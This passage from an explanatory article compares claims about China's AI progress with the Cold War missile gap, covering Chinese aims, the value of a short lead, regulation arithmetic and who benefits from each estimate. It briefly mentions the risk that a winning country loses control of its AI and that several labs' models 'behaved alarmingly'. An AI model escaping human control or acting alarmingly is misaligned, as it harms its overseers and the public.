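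Rendall and colleagues conclude that China "does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence", and government plans support this view. The "AI Plus" plan that China's cabinet published in August 2025 is mostly about spreading AI through industry, public services and daily life. It sets targets for how widely people use AI but no date for AGI.

Company leaders are more ambitious. Eddie Wu, the head of Alibaba, said in September 2025 that AGI was only a beginning and that the ultimate goal was superintelligence. American executives say much the same, and their ambition does not prove that the state has a crash programme. But Chhabra points out that Xi Jinping has devoted a session of the Politburo, the Communist Party's top leadership body, to AI. Chhabra takes this as a sign that Beijing treats AI as a strategic technology and will subsidise its companies to seize world markets, as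 it has in other industries. That would be a serious commercial threat, but seizing markets is a different aim from building superintelligence.

Chinese companies' habit of publishing their models also suggests that Beijing is not racing for a decisive weapon. If Beijing believed that the first country to reach superintelligence would dominate the world, it would be foolish to let its companies give their best work to its rival. Baker suggests that companies publish free models to attract users who will later pay for related services. Chhabra expects Beijing to restrict publication once models become good enough to threaten its control, for example by helping people get round internet censorship. Americans might then mistake a domestic precaution for the start of a secret race.

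None of this proves that China doesn't intend to race for superintelligence. A country short of chips may look uninterested in a race because it can't compete, and its plans could change if it obtained more. Unlike with the Soviet Union in 1960, analysts are unsure of China's capacity as well as its aims, because they don't know how many chips it has. American laboratories openly pursue superintelligence, so Americans may assume that China does too, as earlier analysts assumed that Moscow shared their plans.

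### Would a lead of a few months be decisive?

Chhabra argues that a six-to-nine-month lead in hacking ability "really matters" for national security, because the leading side could find weaknesses and repair or exploit them before the other caught up. In the July test, the best American models completed the simulated network attack in six or seven attempts out of ten, and K3 did so once.

A stronger argument is that a small lead could matter much more if AI helps to build better AI. Suppose capability doubles every 12 months. A country six months behind then has about 71 per cent of the leader's capability. If AI speeds up research until capability doubles every two months, the same six-month lag leaves the follower with one eighth. Some writers think the leader could then disable a rival's nuclear forces, for instance by finding its submarines.

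The argument assumes that research would speed up as much as this example supposes, that the follower would stay the same number of months behind, and that the leader would turn better software into working weapons in time. Rendall and colleagues describe several objections. New ideas must still pass through procurement and production, which slows them down. James Fearon, a political scientist at Stanford, thinks that countermeasures to protect nuclear forces would defeat even a superintelligence. Others expect spies to steal any advantage quickly. The follower may not need spies if distillation works as well as Anthropic says.

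Rendall and his colleagues add a danger that the missile gap did not pose, which is that the country that wins the race might lose control of what it has built. Being first would not protect it then. They want the United States to avoid provoking a race, and their reading of China's aims supports that position. But even if no lead were ever decisive, a government that expected to lose its nuclear deterrent might act rashly in a crisis.

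American intelligence agencies had a similar dispute in 1960 over what a large Soviet missile lead would mean. They knew roughly what a missile would do to an airfield, though, while nobody has any experience of a superintelligence.

### Would regulation hand China the lead?

American politicians and companies most often use the claim that China is close behind in AI to argue against regulation. In March 2025 OpenAI told the White House that the American lead was narrow and shrinking, and asked for protection from state AI laws and for the right to train on copyrighted work. Supporters of a ten-year ban on state AI laws also cited China that year, but the Senate rejected the ban 99 to 1.

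Arithmetic shows how much regulation the lead could bear. Suppose that China keeps up its present pace, and American companies slow to a fraction f of theirs. A lead of L months then lasts

L ÷ (1 − f) months

If rules cut the American pace by 10 per cent (f = 0.9), a seven-month lead would last 70 months, or nearly six years. If they halved the pace, the lead would last 14 months, and if they stopped progress completely, it would last seven. Chinese companies that learn from American models would also slow down, so the lead would last longer than these figures suggest. But a rule that delayed the release of every new model by six months for testing would immediately remove most of the lead in published models, though not the lead in research.

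Competition with China is therefore a weak argument against modest rules and a much stronger one against a long pause. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, wrote in a September 2026 essay calling for the industry to slow down that democracies can slow down only by as much as their lead over China, and he wanted that lead to be as large as possible.

Qian, in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, asked people in Washington how large a lead would be enough and found that none of them had a clear answer. Zilan Qian, who studies AI regulation at the research centre GovAI, argues that the obstacle is psychological. Tests have shown China months behind throughout the past year, but people keep finding other reasons to think it is winning. She examines several, including these:

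- **Talent.** Some prominent researchers have returned to China from the United States. Yet of 100 Chinese-born AI researchers who worked at American institutions in 2019, 87 were still there in 2025. At the end of 2025 DeepSeek had about a twentieth of Anthropic's staff.
- **Electricity.** China generates about twice as much as the United States. Industry uses almost two-thirds of it, and extra power can't replace the advanced chips that China lacks.
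- **Data.** The Chinese state and its companies collect a great deal of information. But only about 1.1 per cent of web content is in Chinese, and companies increasingly improve models with specialised material, which raw data does not supply.

Qian's argument about electricity is partly unconvincing. She notes that China generates less per person than the United States, but a data centre does not depend on electricity per person, and Chhabra says China is adding seven or eight times as much capacity as the United States. Chips are a better reason to doubt claims about Chinese AI. Her general point is sounder. People who count China's engineers or power stations are measuring inputs, and she thinks many of them treat Beijing's stated ambitions as achievements.

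### Who gains from which claim

American laboratories benefit from a lead that is real but fragile. They need customers and investors to believe that their expensive models are better, and they need officials who might restrict chip exports or Chinese models to believe that the advantage could disappear. A ban on Chinese models would remove cheap competitors. According to El Financiero, the warnings have grown just as Anthropic and OpenAI seek trillion-dollar stock market valuations.

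The companies' incentives do not explain everything they say, though. They long cited competition with China as a reason to move fast, but Anthropic, OpenAI and Elon Musk's xAI all backed some form of slowdown after several incidents in which their models behaved alarmingly.

Chip makers gain from the opposite conclusion about export controls. Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, told the *Financial Times* in November 2025 that China was going to win the AI race, while his company was trying to recover its sales there. Later that day he said China was "nanoseconds behind America". If China is nearly level despite the controls, the controls seem pointless, and Nvidia can ask the government to lift them. Bloomberg Intelligence similarly questioned how useful the restrictions were, citing the 3 per cent gap. Chhabra answers that the right comparison is with a world without controls, in which China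 might already be ahead. Neither claim can be tested directly.

Officials have mixed motives. The White House has directed CAISI to evaluate Chinese models, and in 2025 CAISI reported that DeepSeek's were behind American models in performance, cost, security and adoption. The finding made American industry look good and supported warnings against Chinese products. But CAISI publishes its method and many of its scores, and others can repeat most of its tests. Trump has reasons to boast that the United States is leading, because he wants credit for the lead and opposes strict rules.

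Chinese AI companies like to appear level with their American rivals. According to scaling01's *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, Moonshot's K3 beat Fable 5 in 12 of the 35 tests whose results Moonshot published, GPT-5.6 Sol in 19 and Anthropic's older Opus 4.8 in 30. Chinese state media also like to report parity, and China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) repeated the 3 per cent figure within days. Yet the same companies complain about a shortage of chips, which may help them ask for state support or easier access to foreign hardware.

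Some American businesses would lose out if Washington took the alarm about Chinese AI seriously. Polsia, a San Francisco start-up, cut its AI bill from $1 million a month to $100,000 by moving most of its work to a Chinese model, and its founder says he would use Anthropic's if cost were no problem. Airbnb and the delivery company DoorDash also use Chinese models. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser and promotes open software, estimated that open-weight models were only about four months behind, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*. Researchers who want more regulation, or an agreement with China, have a reason to find the Chinese threat overstated. Because people on every side have interests, an estimate is most trustworthy when others can repeat the test behind it.

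### How close is the comparison?

Claims about Chinese AI most resemble the missile gap in how the alarms began and who used them. In 1957, January 2025 and July 2026, people judged a whole country's strength by a single impressive machine. They chose the measure that made the rival look strongest, counting ICBMs but not bombers, or comparing web-page design but not hacking. Companies that wanted money or lighter rules repeated the warnings, as they had done over Japan's Fifth Generation computers. The argument for urgent action depends mostly on what the rival wants and what a lead would allow it to do, which are the least certain questions.

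The main difference is that the missile gap was a forecast that the United States would fall behind, while most current AI estimates describe a measurable American lead. The missile forecasts were many times too high, whereas estimates of China's lag mostly differ from one another by a factor of about two. Mistakes are also corrected sooner, because independent testers evaluate a published model within days.

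Americans have also underestimated China. Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, said in May 2024 that the United States was two or three years ahead in AI. On Epoch's index, the largest gap since 2023 was 14 months. Axios reported that before K3 appeared, industry leaders and policymakers had taken comfort from estimates that the American lead was six to twelve months. Even if K3 did not erase the lead, it came closer to the American frontier than many of them expected. American intelligence similarly underestimated how soon the Soviet Union would build its first atomic bomb.

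Recent evidence suggests the American lead may be growing again. In the autumn of 2026 the US Commerce Department tightened its rules on renting advanced chips to Chinese customers in other Asian countries, and American companies strengthened their defences against distillation. Reuters reported that Zhipu had delayed new models for lack of chips, and Tom's Hardware suggested in late November that China's lag could widen to nine months. If it does, supporters of the controls will say the warnings worked, while sceptics will say the United States was never about to lose its lead.
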